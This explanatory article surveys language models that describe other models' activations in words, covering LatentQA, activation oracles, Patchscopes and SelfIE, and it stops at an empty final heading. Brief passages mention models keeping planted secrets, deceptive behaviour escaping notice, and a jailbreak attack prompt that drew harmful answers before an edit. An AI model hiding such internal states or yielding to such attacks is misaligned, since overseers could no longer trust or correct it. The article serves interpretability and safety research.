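# Language models that translate neural network activations into words

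## What activations are and why one would ask a model to read them

An activation reader is a language model that takes in part of another language model's internal state and describes its contents in ordinary words. That state consists of activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes anew for each text it processes. Nobody can tell what such a list represents just by looking at it. The model under study is the subject model (many papers write "target model"), and the model that describes its activations is the reader (papers also call it a verbalizer, a decoder or an oracle).

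The method dates from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which defined the task, also called LatentQA, of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language. Later designs include activation oracles, which are models trained on a mixture of tasks so that they can answer arbitrary questions, and natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models where one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into the activation.

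Reading activations is useful because tests of a model's behaviour cover only the situations someone thought to try. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow and could let deceptive behaviour go unnoticed.

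### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a short film review can show how one works. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote test sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" and had GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, predict the next word. For a favourable review, the expected word is something like "great".

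The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, this text has 16. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "movie" depends only on the token and its position in the text, so it would be the same in a scathing review that had "movie" in the same position.

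The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector already there. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

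where the attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix known as the unembedding, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next word comes from the top of that list.

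An activation here means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position. GPT-2 small produces 192 of these vectors for the sixteen-token review, about 147,000 numbers in all.

Some of those vectors hold information from tokens other than their own. Attention consists of several "heads" that work in parallel, and Tigges and colleagues traced nine that account for most of the model's performance on this task. Some heads attend to the emotive words, "incredible" and "enjoyed". Two heads in layer 7 add the sentiment to the vector at the second "movie", a neutral word. Later heads copy it from there, and directly from the emotive words, to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The first "movie" can't hold this sentiment because it comes before the adjective, and attention in these models doesn't reach later tokens. What a vector holds also depends on the layer. In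 "Don't doubt it", the vector at "doubt" starts out with negative sentiment and becomes positive after more layers have processed the negation. Across 27 such examples, the sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 in at least 78% of cases with each of the five methods the team used to measure sentiment.

So the information is in the vector, but not in any one of its 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning. Many researchers also think that models pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Barez and colleagues find a good deal of support for this idea, called the superposition hypothesis, but still class it as a hypothesis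 for large language models.

### Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Researchers had ways of getting meaning out of such vectors before they tried using another language model. The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give one score. Tigges and colleagues trained a probe on the adjectives in their toy film reviews and then ran it on ordinary web text. At the extreme ends of the score, its output matched GPT-4's labels of "positive" and "negative" 89% of the time, even though it was trained on only a few dozen words. But a sentiment probe measures only sentiment, so anyone who wants to know whether a review is sarcastic has to collect labelled examples of sarcasm and train another probe.

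The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from the middle of the model and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of the vocabulary. Applied to the last token of the film review at successive layers, it could show at what depth "great" starts to rise in the ranking. However, the unembedding matrix fits vectors from the last layer, and vectors from earlier layers may have a different format. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Both methods still output single tokens, which makes it hard to identify concepts that take more than one token to write. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If only the fragment "photo" appears, one can't tell which word it belongs to.

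A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes about it differently. It approximates the activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx Dz$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, which has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, and $z$ contains the weights, nearly all of which are zero. The output is a weighted list of features. For the film review, it might include one feature that responds to writing about cinema and another that responds to praise. A person or another model still has to work out what each feature means by looking at the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may be illusory or may play no part in the model's computation.

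A free-text description can record which attitude goes with which object. Suppose a film reviewer loved the lead actor, hated the ending and suspects the studio of meddling. A sentiment score averages these attitudes, and a token ranking gives "good" and "bad". An SAE can list praise, disappointment, acting and endings, but the list does not show that the praise is for the acting and the disappointment is for the ending. With free text, researchers can also choose their question after training. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the work on activation oracles, hopes that such readers can serve as probes "on demand", where the researcher only has to write down what to look for.

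Anthropic acknowledges the drawbacks in its summary of that work. An SAE can, at least in principle, account for everything in an activation, including things nobody thought to ask about, while a question-answering reader addresses the question it is given. Probes and SAEs also take almost no compute to run. A reader must generate several tokens per answer, and each token requires a full pass through a language model, so producing the answer takes more compute than producing the activation did. The answer also comes without an explanation of how the reader arrived at it.

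### Putting an activation into a reader

Most readers are fine-tuned copies of the subject model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to adjust its weights for a particular task. The model keeps most of what it learned before, so it only has to learn what is new from the examples.

One way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (2021), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, adding their product to $W$. This can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 at comparable accuracy, according to *S-LoRA* (2023).

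*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the next step with its own film review. The subject model processes the review, and the researchers save three of the model's activations from layer 18. They then write a prompt for the reader model, consisting of the words "Layer 18:", three placeholder tokens (ordinary question marks) and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The prompt does not include the text of the review.

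The reader begins to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer the researchers' code intervenes at the three placeholders and adds one saved activation to each. This is injection. If $h_i$ is the reader's own vector at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the saved activation, the new vector is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the saved activation's direction but discards its length, and the factor in front gives it the length of the vector already at that position. Activations from different layers vary a lot in size, and this step puts them on the same scale. Pan and colleagues had replaced the reader's vector, but Karvonen and colleagues add to it because they saw that replacing it made the reader's activations grow too large during training. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the reader generates its answer,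 which for a favourable review should be "yes".

A copy of the model is a convenient reader because activations can go straight into it. They have the same number of dimensions as the copy's own residual stream, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes. That paper uses such a reader to study whether a model represents its situation as a test. Training the reader also takes little compute. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues needed about a million training examples and ten hours on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip.

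### What a reader's sentence can be true of

If the reader's answer is "positive" and the review is favourable, the answer is correct, but it is not obvious what we have learned about the subject model.

The reader's answer may be true only of the input text. Activations often retain enough of the original wording for a reader to roughly reconstruct the review and then judge it as any competent model would, which is called text inversion. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, question the usefulness of a reader that does only this, since whoever ran the subject model already has the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names text inversion as one reason readers are hard to evaluate.

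An answer is more interesting if it describes something the subject model represents that isn't in the text. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about a person named Alice. The prompt gives no country of origin, but the subject model has learned one in training, and its activations may contain it. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. However, the reader is also a language model with its own knowledge. Anthropic describes a subject model that represents several facts about a user but hasn't combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. A reader trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself and answer "The user is Irish", which would be true of the user but would misreport what the subject model represents.

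The strongest reading is that the answer names something the subject model uses to produce its output. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses, and Barez and colleagues stress that successful decoding cannot rule this out. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction from a small model's activations while it classified real film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting the direction at commas alone accounted for nearly half of that loss. The model therefore did rely on the direction, and a reader's answer can't provide this kind of evidence by itself. Karvonen and colleagues list the inability to verify hypotheses by targeted intervention among the drawbacks of their approach.

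A statement is faithful if it is true of what the subject model represents or uses. A statement can be plausible, or correct about the review, without being faithful. Karvonen and colleagues report that their readers often guess wrong and tend to give an answer even when confidence is low, because they were not trained to express doubt. A reader's denial that a concept is present is also weak evidence that it is absent, since the reader may fail to name a concept that the activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what a reader can put into words.

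### Does a better model make a better reader?

With the older tools, someone has to train new probes and a new dictionary for every new model, then interpret the dictionary's entries. Making the reader from a copy of the subject model might avoid some of this work, because the copy already has the subject model's vocabulary, its world knowledge and its way of encoding both. Barez and colleagues report that starting from a copy usually works better than starting from a different model. A more capable subject model would also give its reader a more capable starting point, which raises the question of whether the reader gets better whenever the subject model does.

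Some of the optimism about scaling concerns training data. Anthropic calls activation oracles scalable on the evidence that they improve with more, and more varied, training data. That is encouraging, but activation readers could still fall behind as the models they read grow.

As models become more capable, the reader improves, but the activations it has to describe may become harder to describe, and this could outweigh the improvement. Barez and colleagues cite recent work that casts doubt on whether all of a model's meaningful computations can be faithfully described in human language. A stronger reader is also better at guessing. It can reconstruct more of the input text and knows more about the world, so its answers could become more accurate even if it reads no more of what is specific to the subject model. Rising accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of better reading unless the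 questions had answers that neither the text nor general knowledge could supply. It would also help to vary the two models separately, by testing a stronger reader on the same subject model and then the same reader on a stronger subject model, although in the second comparison the reader would no longer be a copy of the subject model.

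## Reading without training: Patchscopes and SelfIE

LatentQA and its successors fine-tune the reader. Earlier in 2024, two groups had obtained readable text from activations without any training. They put an activation into an unmodified model and prompted the model to describe it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general recipe with many variants. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed one of these variants, *SelfIE*, and also used its output to edit a model. Both methods rely on a language model's existing ability to repeat, continue or summarise its prompt. If an activation takes the place of a word in the prompt, the model may be able to do the same with the activation.

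### The patching operation

A Patchscope takes two runs. In the first, the subject model $M$ processes a source prompt $S$, and the researcher saves the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ from position $i$ and layer $\ell$. In the second, the reader $M^*$ processes a different text, the target prompt $T$. When this run reaches layer $\ell^*$, the researcher overwrites the vector at position $i^*$ with the saved one:

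$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The bar marks a vector that belongs to the second run. The reader then completes its remaining layers and generates text as usual. The mapping $f$ is optional. It can leave the vector as it is, or it can convert it, which is necessary when the two models have vectors of different lengths. Usually the reader is simply the subject model again. (Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "target model" for the reader, not for the subject model.)

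Suppose we want to know how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, represents the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The phrase is the source prompt, and the vector is taken from its last token, "Wales". The target prompt contains three names with short descriptions from Wikipedia, including "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with "x". This pattern prompts the model to describe "x". The researchers replace the vector at "x" with the one from "Wales" at the same layer, and let the model continue.

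Vicuna generates "Country in the United Kingdom" when given the activation at "Wales" from layer 1 or 2. The activation from layer 3 produces "Country in Europe", layer 4 produces a title held by queens, and layer 5 produces the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. The output for layer 6 names Diana and includes her dates and humanitarian work. The vector at "Wales" seems to incorporate more of the preceding words as it passes through the layers.

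But the source prompt doesn't include her dates or her humanitarian work. The activation may have contained them, or the reader may have identified Diana and added the rest in its later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information. Their method shows that the reader can derive a fact from a vector using its own computation, which is a weaker claim than that the vector stores the fact.

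### The logit lens as a special case

The logit lens is a Patchscope that uses the same model as source and target, leaves the vector unchanged and inserts it at the last layer. Only the unembedding remains after that point, so the wording of the target prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens is the same, except that $f$ is a learned affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

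The logit lens and the tuned lens both skip the model's remaining layers. To test whether using those layers helps, Patchscopes inserts the activation at its original layer into a prompt that repeats each token ("tok₁→tok₁; tok₂→tok₂" and so on). The paper measures how often the result matches the token the model would eventually predict, using four open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt beat both lenses in every model. In the first ten layers, all the methods did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

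### What Patchscopes recovered

With a different prompt, the method can also extract a specific fact. The researchers took the activation at "States" from a passage that mentions the United States, substituted it for the activation at "x" in "The largest city in x", and checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. They tested 1,453 examples across 12 kinds of facts on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and compared the results with linear probes trained for each kind. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of the 12 and significantly less accurate on one. Its accuracy was 47.8% for the chief executive of a company, compared with 5.0% for the probe, and 63.8% for the country a food comes from, compared with 5.1%.

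The largest gaps are probably due more to the probes' limits than to what the activations contain. A probe can only output labels from its training set, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. Few people run two companies, so the correct name for a new company will rarely be among the labels. In an additional test on capital cities, where no two countries share an answer, the probe scored zero and the Patchscope 61.6%. Results were mixed on tasks with only a few possible answers. The Patchscope was clearly better at naming the phase of a substance (91.9% against 73.8%) but no better at naming an athlete's sport. The Patchscope's open vocabulary is a practical advantage, but these results don't show that the activations hold facts a well-trained probe would miss.

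Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a larger model to interpret a smaller one's activations. They put activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, using a learned mapping between the two, and had the larger model describe 200 famous and 200 obscure entities. Its descriptions generally overlapped more with Wikipedia's than those the 7B model produced from its own activations. Patching into the larger model helped less in Pythia, another family of open models, where the smaller model already described entities better than the larger one. The improvement in Vicuna may partly reflect the larger model's own knowledge of the entities.

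A third experiment used patching to repair reasoning. Vicuna 13B can sometimes name the company that created Visual Basic and the CEO of that company, yet fail on "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers ran "the company that created Visual Basic Script" by itself, took the activation at its last token, and used it to replace the activation at "of" in "The current CEO of". On 46 questions where the model could answer both steps separately, accuracy was 50%, compared with 19.57% for the plain question and 35.71% when they told the model to think step by step. But they counted a question as solved if any pairing of source layer and target layer produced the answer. The model's 40 layers allow 1,600 pairings, while each baseline got one attempt. The researchers also had to know where to split each question, and they present the result as a proof of concept,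 not as a competitor to step-by-step prompting.

### SelfIE and editing by description

Chen and colleagues worked mostly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Meta's open chat model, and used an instruction instead of the list of examples. Their interpretation prompt contains a user message of five placeholder tokens, followed by the start of the model's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replace all five placeholders with the same activation at layer 3, and the model completes the reply.

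A fluent model tends to keep going. If the summary reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have supplied only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore give each generated token $t_k$ a relevancy score, which is the difference the activation $h$ makes to the token's probability:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_k) = P(t_k \mid I, t_{<k}, h) - P(t_k \mid I, t_{<k})$$

Here $I$ is the interpretation prompt and $t_{<k}$ is the text generated so far. A token that follows from the preceding words anyway scores near zero. The score can't identify everything the reader adds, because a fact the reader recalls after recognising Everest in the activation would also score high.

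SelfIE checks its readings against known answers using TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. The subject model processes a series of moves, and the reader model must identify from one activation whether, for example, a wooden door is open or closed. Its accuracy was about 60% to 80%, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe needed around 100 labelled examples to do as well. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2 scored lower than the 70B version, mainly because they more often gave an answer that was neither of the two options (27% and 18%, against 4%). Among answers that chose one of the two options, all three sizes were about equally accurate.

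The editing method, which they call supervised control, treats a description as a label for a vector. One picks an activation $v$ whose description is the desired one and adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a single layer until its output at a given position is close to $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \left(v - f_\theta(h^{\ell-1})_i\right)^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the whole layer, not the mapping between models. In one test, the prompt instructed the model to value humans above aliens, and the model did so in all 100 unseen scenarios. After two updates to layer 6 with a target vector whose description concerned equality, it weighed humans and aliens equally in 96 of them. When the updates used a randomly chosen input and target instead, it still put humans first in 95.

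A second method, reinforcement control, needs no target vector. The researchers gave the model a request for instructions to build a Molotov cocktail, read its layer-15 activations with SelfIE, and had LLaMA itself judge whether each description mentioned anything harmful. Eight updates pushed the layer away from outputs with harmful descriptions. Under an attack prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 89.06% of 388 other requests before the edit and 4.4% after it. It still correctly answered 95.85% of the factual questions it had got right before.

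These edits are better evidence than a plausible summary, because the researchers used the descriptions to choose what to change and the behaviour changed accordingly. But the edits can work even if a description is only roughly right. "Something about equality" would have been enough to pick the target for the alien scenarios. The factual questions would not show whether the second model had also started refusing harmless requests.

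### Why it works at all, and at which layers

Nobody trained these models to receive activations in place of words. Chen and colleagues suggest that vectors from different layers may have a common format because all layers share the residual stream, so an earlier layer could still use a later layer's vector. The model can then treat the activation as an unusually informative word. Attention carries its content to later positions, and the model already learned to continue patterns and follow instructions during ordinary training.

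The shared format is only approximate. In normal use, the third layer never receives a vector that 40 layers have already processed. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that nearly all the cases where their method did worse than the probe involved activations from late layers. They think late activations have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes other information harder to reach. In TextWorld, however, Chen and colleagues saw accuracy rise with the depth of the source layer, although they inserted everything at layer 3. The tasks may account for the difference, since a model can probably link a country to its currency in early layers but may need many layers to work out whether a door is still closed after several moves. Some late activations are evidently readable, but users can't easily tell which ones from an untrained reader's output.

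Inserting the activation at a later layer reduces the mismatch but causes other problems. SelfIE became less accurate when the insertion layer was above about 20, perhaps because too few layers remained to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Patchscopes reports another problem, placeholder contamination, in which the model describes the placeholder token instead of the inserted activation. This can happen because the placeholder's original vectors remain in place below the patched layer, where later tokens can attend to them. When Vicuna 13B read the activation for "Paris Hilton", its descriptions went from a type of pasta (the token is "ton", as in "rigatoni") to a hotel company and then, at layers 5 and 6, to the socialite. At layer 7 it described the placeholder, the letter "x", as "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

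### Scale and prompt

The length of the injected vector matters as well as its direction. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, used the same approach to label the features of sparse autoencoders. They asked a model "What does X mean?" and replaced "X" with a feature's direction multiplied by some number. A direction has no natural length, so someone has to choose that number, and the choice significantly affects the quality of the explanation. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), a later paper on training small adapters for this purpose, notes that different vectors need different scales and that most give accurate output only within a narrow range. Outside that range the model still writes fluent, confident descriptions, but they have no basis in the vector.

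Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, handled this by running SelfIE at five scales, from the vector's original length to 50 times that, and keeping the best explanation. The resulting scores are an upper bound on SelfIE's performance, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the five explanations is best. On SAE features, a language model that compared the explanations with existing labels gave SelfIE 40.1 out of 100, against 76.2 for a trained copy of the subject model. Looking up the most similar labelled feature scored 58.5. On ordinary activations, which were scored with a different measure, SelfIE came closer to the trained copy (43.3 against 49.7) and beat the lookup. So SelfIE's weakness is partly specific to isolated feature directions.

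Results also depend on the wording of the prompt, and researchers don't always use the original one. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) prompts its Patchscopes baseline with a direct question instead of a few examples to imitate, and describes this as an adaptation, not an exact reproduction.

### When any layer's answer counts

In the attribute tests, as in the reasoning experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every target layer and counted an example as correct if any output contained the answer. This is a reasonable way to test whether the fact can be recovered from the activation at all. It is much weaker evidence that the method would be useful to someone who doesn't know the fact and has to choose among dozens of conflicting outputs. Lucky guesses also count as correct. If each of 32 layers had an independent 2% chance of producing the right word, at least one would do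 so 48% of the time. Outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true effect is smaller, but it would matter most where there are few plausible answers, such as the names of sports.

In their study of privileged information, Li and colleagues kept this rule when they re-ran Patchscopes on six of the attribute tasks. Averaged over source layers 1 to 15, accuracy was 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.27 for Ministral 8B. Given only the input text and no activation, the same models scored 0.64 and 0.68. In another experiment, with only layer 15 as the source and only the first layer as the target, Llama's accuracy ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 across the tasks and averaged 0.12. Part of this drop may come from the choice of source layer, but it also suggests that the published scores depend a good deal on having many attempts.

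### Patchscopes and SelfIE as baselines

Today the two methods serve mainly as untrained baselines for trained readers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains one reader to work with several subject models, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* both use them this way. The latter chooses each method's best layer on separate validation data, which is stricter than accepting an answer from any layer. A trained reader's lead over Patchscopes therefore depends a good deal on the baseline's prompt, scale and scoring rule, which makes leads from different papers hard to compare.

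Some researchers still use untrained patching in its own right. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the Activation Difference Lens, which combines Patchscopes with the logit lens and steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output) to study how two models' activations differ. Untrained patching can also label SAE features. *Self-explaining SAE features* notes that this requires only the model under study, which can be as small as Gemma 2B, whereas the usual procedure uses a much larger model, such as GPT-4, to write the labels. The two procedures also make different mistakes, so reading both labels for the same feature can help.

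## Readers trained to answer questions: LatentQA and activation oracles

Training a reader on activations should remove much of the guesswork about layers, scales and prompts, because activations become familiar input. Barez and colleagues present LatentQA as a remedy for the mismatch that affects untrained patching. But supervised training needs questions with correct answers, and nobody can determine those answers by looking at an activation.

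### How LatentQA gets its questions and answers

Pan and colleagues get around this by giving the subject model a known property, such as a persona. Each of their 16,732 examples starts with an instruction that sets the property (the control prompt), followed by an ordinary user message (the stimulus) and a reply (the completion). OpenAI's o1, given the control prompt, writes questions and answers about the property.

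Suppose the control prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how long to boil an egg. The question for the reader might be "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". The researchers run the conversation through the subject model, save activations from layer 15, about halfway up, and replace the placeholder vectors at the reader's first layer with them. The reader gets these activations and its question, but not the text of the conversation.

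If the saved activations include the one at the word "pirate" in the control prompt, the reader can get the answer from that vector alone, because it still encodes its own token. The reader would then learn little more than how to recover words. So for part of the data, Pan and colleagues withhold the control prompt's activations and supply only those from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. Attention has carried some information from the instruction to these later positions, and the reader has to learn to find it there. This is hardest with the message alone, because a question about eggs contains no hint of pirates, while a reply full of "Arr" makes the instruction obvious.

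However, the training answers describe the control prompt, and the model that writes them has no access to what the subject model computed. If the subject model didn't follow the instruction, or if the vectors at the user's message contain no trace of it, the correct answer in the dataset is still "Like a pirate", so such examples reward guessing.

### One loss for training and steering

Pan and colleagues call their procedure Latent Interpretation Tuning and compare it to the way developers train language models to answer questions about images. For activations $h$, a question $q$ and an answer made up of tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, the loss is

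$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_k \log P_\phi(a_k \mid h, q, a_{<k})$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reader's weights. The loss is low when the reader gives each token of the correct answer a high probability. The tokens of the question don't count towards it, and the subject model's weights stay fixed.

The trained reader can also be used to steer the subject model. One freezes the reader, picks a question along with the answer one would like to be true, and calculates how the activation would have to change to make that answer more likely:

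$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \, \nabla_h \log P_\phi(a^* \mid h, q)$$

Here $a^*$ is the desired answer and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the answer's log-probability rises as the corresponding number in the activation increases. The activation depends on the subject model's weights, so the gradient can also be computed for those weights and used to change the model instead of a single activation. Pan and colleagues used the reader's loss to make models less biased on stereotyped sentences and to control the sentiment of generated text.

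Steering with a trained reader requires only a question and an answer, whereas SelfIE's supervised control needed an existing activation with a suitable description to serve as the target. The gradient could change the activation in a way that makes the reader produce the answer but leaves the subject model's behaviour unchanged, because neural networks can respond strongly to small, meaningless changes in their input. Checking whether the steering worked therefore requires testing the subject model's behaviour.

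### Readers for one purpose

Most early trained readers were specialized. In *Meta-Models* (2024), published about two months before LatentQA, Costarelli, Allen and Field also trained a model to describe activations. Karvonen and colleagues credit them with showing that such a reader can interpret activations from a different model.

A later reader covers only what an AI assistant has inferred about its user. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce built it for *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They worry that an assistant might, for instance, infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. The reader was better at recovering such beliefs than direct questioning of the assistant, and it still worked in new contexts. It also predicted how the assistant would behave after the researchers made targeted edits to its internal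 computation, which links the reader's answers to something the assistant uses.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a single reader for any question. Their activation oracle accepts one activation or several dozen. It also accepts vectors that no model computed directly, such as the difference between two models' activations or the direction of an SAE feature. The injection formula scales each input vector to the length of the reader's own vector at the placeholder, then adds the two. For example, suppose the reader's vector is $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the saved activation is $v = (24, -7)$, which has length 25. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0.96, -0.28)$. Multiplying by 5 gives $(4.8, -1.4)$, and adding $h$ gives $h' = (7.8, 2.6)$. Multiplying $v$ by ten beforehand would not change the result.

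When the team tried overwriting the placeholders instead, the reader's own vectors at those positions grew 20-fold by an injection point after the first layer and 100,000-fold by one after the second. The team preferred to inject after the second layer because injecting after the first lowered performance by 1% to 11% across three tests on their largest open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training loss on the two smaller open models was about the same either way.

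During training, one copy of the weights in memory serves as both subject model and reader. The code switches the LoRA adapter off to compute the activations and on to answer the question. The training examples are split equally between activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the subject model. On classification questions, the trained readers also worked on activations from 33% and 66% depth, which they hadn't trained on, but they did much worse on activations from the first tenth of the model.

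The million training examples come from three tasks.

| Task | Examples | What the reader has to do | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer, for example, "What is the assistant's tone?" | A language model that saw the instructions |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Answer, for example, "Is this statement true?" | Labels from seven existing datasets |
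| Context prediction | 600,000 | Give the tokens just before or just after the activations | The text itself |

The system-prompt questions are Pan and colleagues' dataset. Half of the examples include every activation from the chosen part of the conversation, as in the original dataset, and the other half include only one to three activations.

The classification datasets cover properties such as sentiment, verb tense, named entities and whether one sentence follows from another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 phrasings of each question template so that the reader would not depend on one wording. Two thirds of these examples contain only one activation, because the reader could often reconstruct the text from a longer sequence and classify the text instead. Readers trained on activations from a fixed position generalised poorly, so the researchers varied the position from one to five tokens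 before the end.

Context prediction is the easiest task to scale because it needs no labels and can use any amount of text. Here half the text came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The tokens to predict never overlap with the tokens that supplied the activations, so the reader can't succeed by copying. But in half of these examples, around 300,000, the reader must predict the preceding text. This directly trains text inversion, which makes a reader's correct answers hard to interpret.

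### What the mixture contributes

To find out which training data mattered, Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained copy of the model with readers trained on system-prompt questions alone, on those questions plus classification, and on all three tasks. They ran 12 combinations of model and test, with tests that included secret words, made-up biographies and unfamiliar classification tasks. Training on all three tasks gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

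Each step in that comparison added both variety and quantity. A second experiment, on Qwen3-8B, tested their effects separately. Two readers each trained on 400,000 examples. The first reader's examples were system-prompt questions and classification, while 60% of the second's were context prediction. The second reader did better on most measures, although it trained on far fewer actual questions and answers. A third reader, trained on the full million examples, did best overall.

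This shows that adding context prediction helps at a fixed size. It is weaker evidence that diversity helps in general, because it tests one added task on one model, and context prediction may simply be a good task. The team also tried adding questions about SAE features, generating descriptions of about 45,000 features for roughly $1,000. The results were mixed and they left the task out, so more variety doesn't always help.

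The benefit also depended on the model and the test. On tests where a model keeps a planted secret, the reader trained only on system-prompt questions came within a standard error of the best earlier methods that use the model's internals. But its accuracy at inferring the user's gender fell from 91% with the best learning rate to 65% with the second best, while the reader trained on the full mixture gave fairly stable results across nearly all the rates tried. On Qwen3-8B, the additional tasks brought much larger gains. The reader for Claude Haiku 3.5, the one closed model in the study, isn't strictly comparable with the others because it used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, took activations from a single layer and overwrote the placeholders.

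### Oracles on ordinary reasoning

Most of these tests used models with a planted property. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on that model's ordinary chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They asked questions such as "Is the model uncertain about something?" at various points in 33 chains of thought. A language model judge classed 49.4% of the 77 responses as vague or generic. A typical response was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit almost any maths problem.

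When the responses were specific, they were often wrong. During a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". This is a standard textbook example of counting with repeated items, so the oracle seems to have identified the type of problem but made up the details. Some errors were further from the actual problem. On a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answers mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by two hens.

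Jakkli and colleagues also gave the subject model arithmetic problems and had the oracle predict the answer just before the model wrote it. The oracle repeatedly answered "10" or "12", whatever the problem. They didn't check whether the correct number ranked high among the oracle's less likely outputs, so those outputs may have contained some information about the answer. They then asked the oracle why the model was about to change course at about 2,300 points in its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. This fell to about 5% once they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

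The oracle did better on tasks close to its training. Within chains of thought, it recovered preceding tokens with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.45, against 0.20 for a language model that was given the same tokens as text. It also detected a slight push towards pirate talk before the subject model's writing showed any change. The system prompts it trained on included instructions to act like a pirate, so this task was also fairly close to its training.

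Jakkli and colleagues suspect that the limitations come more from the training data than from the approach, since the oracle was trained on web pages and chat logs, not reasoning. In the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they still treat the results as evidence against using the released oracles as general safety tools, but they think the limitations can probably be fixed.

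### A revised recipe

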